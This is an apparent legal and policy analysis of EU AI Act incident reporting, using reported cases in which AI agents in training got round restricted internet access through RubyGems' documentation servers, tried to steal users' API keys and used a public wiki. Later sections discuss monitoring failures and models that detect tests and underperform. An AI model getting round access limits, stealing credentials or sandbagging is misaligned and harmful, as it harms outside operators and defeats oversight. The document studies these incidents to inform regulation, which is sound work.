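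During a training run, OpenAI gave the agents tasks such as filling in spreadsheets and writing reports, but no unrestricted internet access. The agents used RubyGems to get round this restriction. When someone uploads a package, a related service called RubyDoc automatically builds documentation for it. The agents wrote packages that made RubyDoc's servers fetch publicly available documents from UK government websites, and then uploaded the documents to RubyGems in new packages.

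More seriously, on 12 May, agents also tried to steal users' API keys, which would have let them publish packages in other people's names. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* quotes the Nightingale Collective as saying that the method could have worked only under narrow conditions and relied on a flaw nobody discovered until July. RubyGems found no evidence that the theft succeeded, but the researchers could not rule it out. OpenAI said it could not verify the claim that its agents had tried to exploit such flaws.

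RubyGems knew in May that it was under attack, but not by whom. The Nightingale Collective named OpenAI's agents on 11 September. OpenAI then confirmed their involvement, telling reporters that the agents had used the platform "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible.

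It is not known when OpenAI first learned of the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possibilities. Either the company still could not find the attack in its own logs after the wiki and Hugging Face incidents, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. Failing to find the attack would cast doubt on OpenAI's monitoring, while choosing not to contact RubyGems would cast doubt on its reporting.

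### What OpenAI told the AI Office

Press accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, which carries the Reuters story, says the report was about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, says OpenAI did not report the wiki incident.

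Regnier's words, as ABC Color quotes them, may explain the conflict. He said that the Commission was aware of the wiki incident and had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, but the quotation does not specify which incident the report covered. He may have meant OpenAI's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But he was answering questions about the wiki, and Reuters understood him to mean a report on it, so OpenAI probably did report the wiki incident. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived.

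A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. No later filing appears to be public. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly. That inference is much weaker if the company did report the wiki incident, which caused less harm than the attack on RubyGems.

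*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests why a company might report more than it must. Signatories recognise in a recital of the Code that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a report harms a company less than it might fear. OpenAI had also just publicly admitted that the industry needed better standards for disclosing such incidents, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

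Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had found several more websites that OpenAI's agents had apparently used without authorisation. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. How the AI Office treats low-harm incidents will therefore matter for many cases besides the German wiki and RubyGems incidents.

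### The template and the deadlines

The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, providers can use it to show that they comply with the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c), and its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code. That commitment requires providers to state, among other things, when the incident happened, what harm resulted, which model was involved and what they have done in response.

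If OpenAI had filled in the template for the wiki incident, it would have had little to enter under harm. Its answer about the model could have shown whether the agents ran on a product already on sale. But a company has a reason to fill in the template only once it has decided that the event is, or may be, a serious incident.

The deadlines in Measure 9.3 depend on the type of harm, and neither incident fits any of them well:

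| Deadline for the first report | German wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No disruption of this kind | Registrations stopped but resumed after four days, so the disruption was not irreversible |
| 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful, since anyone may edit the site, though some agents tried to exploit its flaws | Arguable, since agents ran their own code on RubyDoc's servers and tried to steal keys |
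| 10 days: death of a person | None | None |
| 15 days: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | None shown | Extra work for the operators, but no proven theft |

Whether OpenAI was late could depend on which deadline applied. OpenAI knew by about 11 September at the latest that its agents had attacked RubyGems, so any deadline ran from then or earlier. A five-day deadline had passed by 18 September, when Euractiv reported that there was no formal report, but a 15-day deadline would have left OpenAI up to about a week. If the attack was not a serious incident, no deadline applied.

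For the wiki incident, the starting date matters more. A report that reached the Commission by 7 September would be prompt if OpenAI learned of the incident on 4 September, when the researchers published. If its leadership had known for weeks, as Reuters reported, the five-day deadline would have passed long before, and perhaps the 15-day one too. The Commission could settle this by disclosing when the report arrived and what OpenAI wrote in it about when it learned of the incident.

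OpenAI has since set its own deadlines. Under a voluntary framework announced on 16 September, it aims to publish simple cases of misalignment within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no deadline for complex cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face incident would have been a complex case.

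This framework covers some harmless events for which the Code has no deadline. In one of the first six cases OpenAI published under it, models used a software repository as a message board, much as the agents had used DseWiki (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes all six). But the wiki and RubyGems incidents affected outsiders, so OpenAI would probably have treated them as complex cases, for which the framework sets no deadline. The framework is also meant for informing the public, so publishing a case under it does not replace a report to the AI Office.

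### Whether harm must have happened

The main legal difficulty is that Article 3(49) requires one of its four listed harms to have happened. The scholarly analysis *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds it odd that a law otherwise built on risk defines a serious incident as a risk that has already materialised. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that counts events that "did or could have caused harm". This would cover the attempted theft of API keys at RubyGems whether or not it succeeded.

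The harm is also hard to see when thousands of agents each do something trivial. None of the 14,666 edits to DseWiki would have mattered alone. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one event. The AI Office will face the same difficulty when it applies the definition of a serious incident to swarms of agents.

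Lawyers disagree even about the Hugging Face break-in, which was more serious than either incident here. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, since it caused none of the four harms. They note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. They cite *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) for support, but that paper concludes that OpenAI did have to report the break-in, although future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

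Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion is more convincing for a company that has signed the Code. A court may disregard the Commission's guidelines, but Signatories have agreed to follow such guidance, and the Code has its own deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. That deadline would have little purpose if such breaches counted only when they also caused one of the four harms. A company that has not signed the Code could rely more successfully on the text of Article 3(49) alone.

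If the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, RubyGems is a borderline case. In both, agents ran code on other people's servers without permission, so the incidents differ in how serious they were. OpenAI could argue that its agents copied only public documents and that the service recovered within days. The AI Office could reply that the agents also tried to steal keys that would have let them tamper with other people's software. The wiki incident is much harder to fit within the definition, and it is already an example of what worries Bastians and Herbosch, an incident that falls outside the duty to report.

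Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue more broadly against waiting for harm. They discuss the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require reports of "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the incident shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They conclude that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report the Hugging Face break-in under any of these laws.

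That conclusion does not carry over to the EU, where the wording is different. The Act has a far lower threshold for harm. A single death is enough, whereas one of the American categories requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. But the Act has no category for a model that deceives its developer without causing harm, so an agent that hid its actions from OpenAI's engineers and hurt nobody might be reportable in California but not in the EU.

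Two of their arguments do apply in Europe. First, if companies report only disasters, governments learn little they did not already know. Second, a company often cannot tell how serious an event was until it has investigated, so a law that requires reports only for serious events may not produce the information needed to judge them. Four months after the RubyGems incident, for example, it was still uncertain whether anyone had lost an API key. The Code lets a company report before it knows the root cause, but that does not help if the company decides no report is due.

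A lower threshold could send the AI Office more reports than it can handle. Arnold and Llerena suggest short reports for a wide range of events, longer ones for the worst, and periodic reporting for much of the rest. That seems workable, but the EU would probably have to amend Article 3(49) first.

### Systems, models and products nobody has sold

Article 3(49) refers to an AI system and Article 55 binds model providers, but this difference should not matter much in these two incidents. An agent is an AI system in any ordinary sense, and recital 115 links it to the provider of its model.

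Whether Article 55 covers a model that the provider has never put on the market is less clear. TNW says the duties begin once a model is on the market, and notes that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in chiefly on an internal research model that it never released. The Act gives this view some support. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release.

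However, Article 55(1)(b) expressly requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and recital 115 also mentions development. These references would have little effect if the duties covered only events after release. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also reads the Code's reporting commitments as covering a model's entire lifecycle.

The two sets of provisions are compatible if both depend on whether the model eventually reaches the market. If a provider releases the model, the Act covers the risks from its development, and an incident during training is part of its history. If the provider never releases it, Articles 2(8) and 3(63) probably keep it outside the reporting duty. This reading is awkward to apply because nobody may know at the time of an incident whether the model will be released, so a cautious provider would report anyway.

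OpenAI has not said publicly which models powered its agents on DseWiki. The RubyGems agents were in a training run, which may have been for a new model or a new version of one already on sale. If it was a new version, the company could hardly claim that the product was still at the research stage. These uncertainties also affect enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report from October, notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the agent incidents the AI Office has requested information about.

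Arnold and Llerena think a law on incident reporting should cover unreleased models. Developers use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with safeguards switched off for testing, so the worst surprises may come before release. This is a good reason to amend the law, but it does little to settle what Article 55 means now.

### Reassessment without a report

A provider may have to reassess a model if an incident undermines its justification for accepting the risk, even if it does not have to report the incident to the AI Office because nobody was harmed or perhaps because the model was never for sale. Three of the grounds listed in Measure 7.6 could apply to these incidents: near misses, events involving similar models, and new developments suggesting that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

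The attempted theft at RubyGems is a strong candidate for a near miss. With stolen keys, agents could have published altered packages under trusted names, and any company that installed them would have run the altered code. A near miss requires only that a serious incident could have happened, and RubyGems confirmed to the researchers that the method was viable. The attempt could therefore qualify even if, as OpenAI could argue, the method worked only in rare circumstances and its agents were looking for public documents. The wiki incident is a weaker example because it is hard to name a serious harm that the agents nearly caused.

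The ground for similar models matters if the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never sold. Suppose OpenAI was training a successor to a product already on the market, and the successor had much the same abilities and tools. An incident with the successor would be a ground for reassessing the product. OpenAI might object that a research model is not legally a general-purpose model and so cannot be a similar model. That objection would not affect the ground for new developments that suggest the assessment is inaccurate, because Measure 7.6 does not limit these to any kind of model.

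The wiki incident is most likely to matter as such a development. A provider might have accepted the risk of losing control of a model, one of the four compulsory risks, because it believed that its agents would stay offline if they weren't given internet access and that staff would notice within a day if they got online anyway. Either incident could undermine this reasoning even if it harmed no one. The RubyGems agents' behaviour would contradict the first belief. The wiki agents posted on a public website for more than five weeks, which would cast doubt on the second unless staff had noticed and let them continue.

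Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI relied on such reasons. It may also have had good grounds for treating the incidents as irrelevant to its products, for example if it monitors customers' agents far more closely than those in training. It would still need to check whether its models had learned in training to get around restrictions. If agents that copied answers from the wiki scored better on their tasks, training may have reinforced the copying, and a model on sale could still have the habit.

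Hennis suggests that watching public forums for patterns of use, one of the Code's methods for monitoring models on the market, would have found the wiki agents. It might have, but the method is meant for products that customers are using, and OpenAI had a more direct source in the logs of its own training runs. According to act legal, the Commission considers it essential that, before a serious incident occurs, providers set up processes to track and document relevant information. If a provider cannot establish what its agents did in May, it will struggle to show in September that its justification still holds.

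## May the provider add mitigations and carry on?

After a serious incident, a company usually starts with a fix, such as blocking the attackers' accounts, adding a filter or retraining the model to refuse certain requests, and keeps the model on sale. Under the Code this is sometimes enough, depending on whether the company's reasons for accepting the risk still hold and whether the risk itself is still acceptable.

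| What the incident shows | What the provider must do | May it keep selling the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasons for accepting the risk still hold | Add mitigations as appropriate | Yes |
| Its reasons no longer hold, but the risk may still be acceptable | Carry out a full reassessment and write a new justification, even if a fix is already in place | No clause settles this |
| The risk is unacceptable, or soon will be | Restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and assess the risk again | Only once the remaining risk is acceptable |

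### When the earlier reasons still hold

The duty in Measure 1.2 to address serious incidents "as appropriate" applies whether or not the provider updates its Model Report. A provider whose justification for accepting the risk still holds after the incident may therefore add a safeguard and carry on.

The words "as appropriate" leave the provider less freedom than they seem to. The glossary, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Measure 5.1 also requires safety mitigations to be robust against deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), so a filter that blocks only the exact wording the attackers used would be very unlikely to qualify.

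The hypothetical provider relied on its model's low test score and on monitoring customers' use. Suppose the provider assumed in its Model Report that the monitoring might take an hour to detect an attack. Criminals then steal a hospital's patient records in the 40 minutes before the monitoring stops them. The incident is serious, but the provider had allowed for this kind of event when it accepted the risk, so it may cut the detection time to five minutes without rewriting its justification.

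A useful test is whether the provider would still accept the risk without the new safeguard. If so, the safeguard is an extra. If not, the old justification has already failed, because it did not include that safeguard.

### When the reasons no longer hold

If an incident has materially undermined the justification, the provider must carry out a full reassessment. The wording of Measure 7.6 does not support skipping it on the grounds that a fix has repaired the justification. The duty arises when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined", and a later fix does not change the fact that it was.

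The fix also replaces part of the provider's original reasoning for accepting the risk. If attackers evade the hypothetical provider's monitoring by splitting their work into harmless-looking pieces, the provider might add a filter that links a customer's requests over several days. Its decision to keep selling the model then depends on this filter, which is not in the Model Report and has never been through a full assessment.

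The updated Model Report must contain current versions of everything in Measures 7.1 to 7.5, based on the results of the full reassessment, so adding a paragraph about the incident to the old report would not be enough. The provider must give the new justification, describe the limitations of its safeguards, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

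Under Appendix 3.3, the amount of testing a safeguard needs depends on how much the decision relies on it, and evaluators must consider whether anyone has already circumvented it. The hypothetical provider originally relied mostly on its model's low test score, so it could test its monitoring fairly lightly. If the incident shows that the score is a poor guide to what the model can do on real networks, the provider has to rely mainly on its safeguards and must test them much more thoroughly.

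A provider that reassesses the risk with proper tests and still finds it acceptable can keep selling the model on the same terms, but its decision then rests on new reasons that the AI Office can read.

### When the risk is no longer acceptable

Measure 4.2 applies if the provider does not determine the risk to be acceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon won't. It must then ensure that the risk is acceptable, and will remain so, before it proceeds. In particular, it must:

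- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
- implement safety or security mitigations;
- carry out another round of risk identification, risk analysis and acceptance determination.

The word "and" joins these steps, so neither mitigations nor a restriction on sales can replace a new assessment. A company that limits its model to vetted customers must still assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

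The phrase "as necessary" applies only to the market measures. A provider could read it to mean either that it must choose whichever measure is strong enough, or that it need not take any if mitigations are sufficient. A provider that can install a filter within an hour would prefer the second reading. However, it must ensure that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds, and it won't know whether the filter works until the new round of assessment, so some restriction will normally be necessary in the meantime.

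The provider's response can be limited. Measure 4.2 gives changes to licences and usage restrictions as examples, so a provider might switch off the model's ability to run code, or offer that ability only to vetted customers, while ordinary use continues. Whether this is enough depends on the risk. For example, restricting cyber tasks would not stop a model from helping people make biological weapons.

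How the provider distributes its model also limits its options. If customers reach the model through the provider's own servers, the provider can cut off their access immediately. If it has published the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can stop offering new copies and help others defend themselves, but effectively recalling the copies people have already downloaded is practically impossible. The acceptance determination before release should be stricter for such models because the provider will have few ways to correct a mistake.

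Taking a model off sale may not be enough either. Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale, so a provider that considers the risk unacceptable cannot let its own engineers keep using the model as before after withdrawing it from customers.

### Resolving the incident takes more than a fix

The Code also defines an incident as resolved only once the provider has mitigated the related systemic risks and taken steps to assess them and, where it can, to repair the harm. A new filter may therefore mitigate the risk without resolving the incident, because installing it does not assess the risk.

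It is less clear how much assessment the definition requires. The acceptance determination is part of systemic risk assessment, and the glossary extends each definition to grammatical variations of the term. On that reading, a provider that must "assess" the related risks must also decide again whether they are acceptable. It could not close a serious incident without a new decision on those risks, even if its Model Report needed no update.

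The provider could point out that Measure 1.2 also uses "assess" for light, automated tests, so the word does not always refer to the whole sequence. It could also point out that the definition requires only that the provider has adopted measures to assess the risk, which could mean that it has started an assessment without finishing it.

The first reply is reasonable if the justification still holds, in which case a short, documented check of the affected risks should be enough. The second is weak because ending the four-weekly updates to the AI Office would make little sense before anyone knows whether the risk is acceptable. If the incident has undermined the justification, the better view is that the incident remains unresolved until the provider completes the full reassessment.

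A company that declares an incident resolved early no longer has to send reports every four weeks, but it then has only 60 days to submit the final one. That report must include a root cause analysis that covers any failure or circumvention of the safeguards. A company that does not yet understand what happened therefore has good reason to wait before declaring the incident resolved.

### Does the fix itself need an assessment first?

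Under Measure 7.6, if a deliberate change to the model triggers an update of the Model Report, the provider must complete the update and the full reassessment before releasing the change. A safety fix is a deliberate change. If the rule applied to every fix, the provider would have to leave the faulty version on sale for weeks while it tested the fix.

The wording avoids this result in most cases, because the change itself must trigger the update. Usually the incident is the trigger, and the fix is a response to it. A fix that only lowers the risk also gives no reason to doubt the justification. Samwald and colleagues wrote the Code to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so a reading that delays urgent fixes would be hard to defend.

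Some fixes change more than the fault, however, and the answer depends on the type of fix:

- **A filter or an account block.** This leaves the model's abilities as they were, so the provider can normally introduce it at once. The glossary counts a version with different safeguards as a different version of the same model, and the provider must describe it in its next Model Report.
- **Retraining the model to refuse requests.** This changes how the model tends to behave. It can also hide a problem, and Measure 7.3 itself gives the example that training on undesirable behaviour may make future instances harder to identify. The provider should at least run light tests first. If the change could materially increase any systemic risk, it must finish a full reassessment before release.
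- **A fix inside a more capable version.** The increase in capability can trigger an update by itself, even if the company presents the release as a safety measure. If it does, the provider must complete the full reassessment before release.

A provider that needs to act quickly should therefore release the fix separately from any upgrade. It could also restore an earlier version of the model, if that version lacks the fault and the reasons for accepting its risk still hold. Those reasons may no longer hold, because an incident often reveals a weakness that earlier versions share.

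### How long the provider may take

If an update does not result from a deliberate change, the provider "should" finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it. A provider that knows its monitoring has failed therefore cannot wait until it also knows why. The Code does not specify a number of days.

The closest benchmark is the minimum of 20 business days that Appendix 3.4 suggests for most tests. The provider then has to analyse the results, estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and approve the new report. Six to eight weeks seems defensible if the provider needs new tests. A provider that can rely on existing tests should be much quicker. Six months would be very hard to defend, since the Code already sets that interval for routine updates on a provider's most capable models.

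Under Measure 7.7, the provider must give the AI Office access to the new Model Report within five business days of confirming the update. An update is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the provider's own procedures require, so the provider controls when the five days begin, and slow approval postpones the deadline. The only limit on that delay is the requirement to finish the update within a reasonable time.

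It is doubtful whether, after an incident, a provider may also use the extension of up to 15 business days, which requires an interim report. The extension's stated purpose is to make it easier to place a model on the market, and a model involved in an incident after release is already on the market. But the clause expressly covers updates to a report as well as first reports, though the drafters may have meant updates that accompany the launch of a new version. Until the AI Office gives guidance, a provider would be wise to ask before relying on the extra time.

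### Must sales stop during the reassessment?

No clause of the Code expressly suspends sales while a provider reassesses its model. During the reassessment, the provider may know that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, but not yet know whether the risk is acceptable. Whether it may keep selling the model during those weeks depends on how one reads Measure 4.2.

The Code's wording is a good argument for suspension. A Signatory may proceed with making the model available only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Measure 4.2 mentions withdrawal and recall, which make sense only for a model already on the market, so "proceed" must include keeping it available. If a provider's justification no longer holds, its old decision is still on file, but nothing supports it. The duty to restrict or withdraw applies when risks "are not determined to be acceptable", which fits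 a provider that no longer has a valid determination as well as one that has found the risk unacceptable.

The rule on deliberate changes supports this reading. If an upgrade undermines the justification, the provider must finish reassessing before it sells the new version, even though the upgrade may turn out to be harmless. It would be odd to be more lenient with a model whose safeguards criminals have already defeated. Without a suspension, the provider also has less reason to hurry, because it keeps earning money from the model during the reassessment.

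The case against suspension starts with Measure 7.6, which sets deadlines for updating the Model Report. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before releasing the change, but in other cases it has a reasonable time. If the drafters had wanted sales to stop after an incident, this was the obvious place to say so. They also had a practical reason for the difference, since a company can delay an upgrade, but businesses already depend on the model when an incident happens.

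The six-monthly update also requires a full reassessment, and nobody would suggest that companies must take their best models off the market twice a year. So a provider can keep selling during a full reassessment. But a routine reassessment begins while the old justification still stands, so this argument doesn't show what should happen once that justification has failed.

Automatic suspension could also make companies less willing to admit that they have grounds for reassessment. The threshold is low, and a near miss with a competitor's model may meet it. If admitting this took a company's own model off the market for six weeks, its staff would be under pressure to find the near miss irrelevant. Suspension may also harm people who rely on the model, such as hospitals that have built it into their software or security teams that use it to find flaws before attackers do.

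On balance, the Code does not automatically suspend sales, but Measure 4.2 does not let a provider carry on by default. Once the provider knows that its old reasons have failed, it must decide whether its current evidence is enough to accept the risk for now. The safety margin must reflect uncertainty about both the assessment and the safeguards, and that uncertainty is greater after such an incident. The provider may keep selling the model if it can still show that the risk is acceptable, perhaps with temporary restrictions. Otherwise, it must restrict or withdraw the model until it can.

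A provider has to form some view of whether the risk will be acceptable before the final tests are in, even though the Code never mentions a provisional determination. Measure 4.2 also applies when a provider can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, and the provider cannot judge this without considering the likely result of its reassessment. It should write down its view at the time, with reasons, because the decision to keep selling is one of the key decisions it must be able to show the AI Office.

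### A calendar for an invented cyber breach

Suppose criminals use the hypothetical provider's model to break into an insurance company and steal customer data. The dates below count Monday to Friday as business days and ignore public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 1 September | The provider learns that its model was involved and blocks the criminals' accounts | The discovery |
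| Fri 3 September | Its logs show that the criminals evaded the monitoring, so it adds a filter | The investigation; the "reasonable" time for the update starts |
| Mon 6 September | It sends the first incident report and starts new tests | Five days after the discovery, for the report |
| Fri 1 October | The tests end | 20 business days of testing |
| Mon 4 October | It sends an intermediate incident report | Four weeks after the first report |
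| Fri 15 October | It accepts the risk again, approves the new Model Report and considers the incident resolved | No fixed deadline |
| Fri 22 October | The AI Office gets access to the new Model Report | Five business days after approval |
| Fri 12 November | Last day for access if the provider may use the extension | A further 15 business days |
| Tue 14 December | It sends the final incident report | 60 days after the incident was resolved |

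The provider meets every deadline here, yet it sells the model for six weeks after learning that its justification has failed. The AI Office sees the complete new reasoning 51 days after the discovery, or 72 days if the extension applies. The Office gets some information earlier, because the incident reports must describe what the provider has done or intends to do, and the extension would require an interim report.

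If the provider waited until the end of September to start its tests, on the ground that it was still looking for the root cause, nearly everything after that would be delayed by about a month. No numerical deadline would prevent this. The AI Office could object only that the provider had taken longer than was reasonable, or that it should have restricted the model while it waited.

The result may also be less favourable. Suppose the testers copy the criminals' methods, and the model now takes over 16 simulated networks instead of 9. The provider still expects planned upgrades to add 3, which gives 19, below its limit of 20. But this total includes no allowance for abilities the testers have missed. They previously estimated that better testing might add 5 networks, and it added 7, so they can hardly assume they will miss nothing this time. An allowance of even one network would bring the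 total to the limit.

The provider's own Framework now allows it to sell the model only to vetted security firms, with a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. Improving the monitoring is no longer enough, because the provider had accepted monitoring as sufficient only below the limit. The provider should restrict sales on 1 October, when the test results make the outcome foreseeable, rather than wait until managers approve the report on 15 October. It must then assess the restricted model. It can reuse the new capability results, but if the filter needs another 20 business days of testing from 4 October, the tests will end on 29 October.

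### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example of relying on an interim fix. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push its nose down. Eight days later, Boeing told pilots to use an existing procedure, without naming MCAS. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive to the same effect.

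On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that, even with the directive in force, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years without a software fix. They assumed that 99 of every 100 pilots would respond correctly, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, FlightGlobal reports. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

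The FAA's head told Congress that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient, according to Aerospace America. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process for assessing risk after an accident (summarised by HSToday) but lacked measurable data on pilots' reactions (reported by the Flight Safety Foundation). The estimate therefore depended on an assumption about those reactions that the first crash had put in doubt. An AI provider would repeat this mistake if it assumed without evidence in its reassessment that the repaired monitoring would catch 99% of attacks.

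The comparison fails in several ways. The FAA was a regulator judging another organisation's product, whereas an AI provider judges its own. The FAA could estimate future crashes from a known fault and the expected size of the fleet, but AI providers have few comparable statistics, and attackers adapt to each new safeguard. However, a provider that runs its model on its own servers can install a fix for all customers within hours, while airlines waited months for new software.

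## What evidence defeats the earlier decision

An acceptance determination is the conclusion of an argument, and an incident undermines it only by weakening that argument. Philosophers and safety engineers call evidence that does this a defeater. A provider that knows which part of its argument an incident has weakened knows what it has to redo, and can roughly calculate how much confidence it should have left.

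### Rebutting and undercutting evidence

*Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) summarises the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion.

Suppose a visitor sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is. If the owner tells her he painted it white, she has a reason to believe that it isn't red. If she instead notices a red lamp shining on the wall, she can no longer judge its colour by looking, but she has learned nothing about the paint.

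An incident can provide undercutting evidence by showing that a safety test was worthless. Even if the model is as safe as the provider thought, the provider can no longer show it, which can be enough to require a full reassessment.

Engineers use the same distinction for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) support the main claim of such an argument with narrower claims, and support those with evidence. In one of their examples, engineers trust their method for judging whether test results are correct because it worked well on the previous version of their system. If the requirements have changed since then, that record is weak evidence about the current version, even if nobody has found an error. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it relied on tests run before it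 gave a model new tools.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) adds a third category, undermining defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence itself is unreliable. The distinction is useful after an incident because the remedy differs. If a software bug made the hypothetical provider miscount the networks its model took over, the provider can fix the bug and rerun the test. If the count was right but the simulated networks are unlike real ones, the provider needs a different test.

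### Doubts that nobody has investigated yet

Right after an incident, the provider usually doesn't know what went wrong. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses the term "doubt" for a defeater that nobody has investigated. In this method, a doubt about one claim leaves that claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim. The safety case remains unresolved until someone confirms or refutes the doubt.

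If the investigation confirms the doubt about the original argument, the developers must change the argument, and perhaps the system too, unless the flaw is minor enough to accept. If it refutes the doubt, the argument stands, and the developers can keep a record of the doubt and its refutation for anyone who later has the same worry.

A provider using this method would treat its justification as unsettled from the day it learned of an incident that might bear on it. The Code does not require a safety case or mention defeaters, so a Signatory may use another method. But this method supports presuming that an unexplained incident puts the justification in doubt.

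The method is limited here because Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers to resolve defeaters while building or reviewing the case, whereas an incident raises one when customers already depend on the product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update a safety case after deployment among the questions that still need research.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that developers record the assumptions they used to judge each doubt, such as that the test data were representative, so that reviewers can reopen the question when circumstances change. It describes these records as especially important for doubts that the developers dismissed. It also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which can create false confidence. A provider could create a similar false impression in its Model Report by listing only far-fetched conditions under which its justification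 would fail.

### What an incident can reveal

Most incidents that matter to an acceptance determination reveal one or more of six things:

| What the incident reveals | What it contradicts or weakens | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do more than the tests showed | The claim that the model is below a risk tier | Rebutting, if the model has in fact reached the tier |
| The model tends to do something the testers missed | The claim that it can be trusted not to do this | Rebutting for that claim, undercutting for the tests |
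| A safeguard failed | The claim that the safeguard prevents this harm | Rebutting |
| A test does not predict real behaviour | The step from the test result to the real world | Undercutting |
| The provider overlooked a route to harm | The step from the listed scenarios to the overall risk | Undercutting |
| Harm is more likely or more severe than estimated | The risk estimate | Rebutting, if the error exceeds the safety margin |

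How much each finding weakens the earlier decision depends on the provider's argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause harm, that controls would stop it from doing so, and that it can be trusted not to. Evidence of a new ability mainly weakens the first argument.

Discovering a tendency that the earlier assessment missed can cast doubt on more of its results than discovering a missed ability. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming in it. If the logs of a cyber incident show that the model did this, the provider has reason to doubt every test the model could have recognised, including its tests on biological weapons. The provider need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, but few would then qualify.

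A safeguard can pass its tests and still fail. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a company that has successfully tested its emergency protocol. Evidence that staff might not follow the protocol in a real emergency would defeat the claim that the test was representative. More tests of the same protocol would not help, because the weakness is in how the company behaves outside the tests.

**Tests that do not predict real behaviour.** The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest that providers can show this partly by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. This documentation is a good place to start after an incident. If the hypothetical provider noted before release that real companies run older software than its simulated networks,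 and the criminals exploited old software, then the provider knew about the weakness and must explain why it thought the weakness did not matter.

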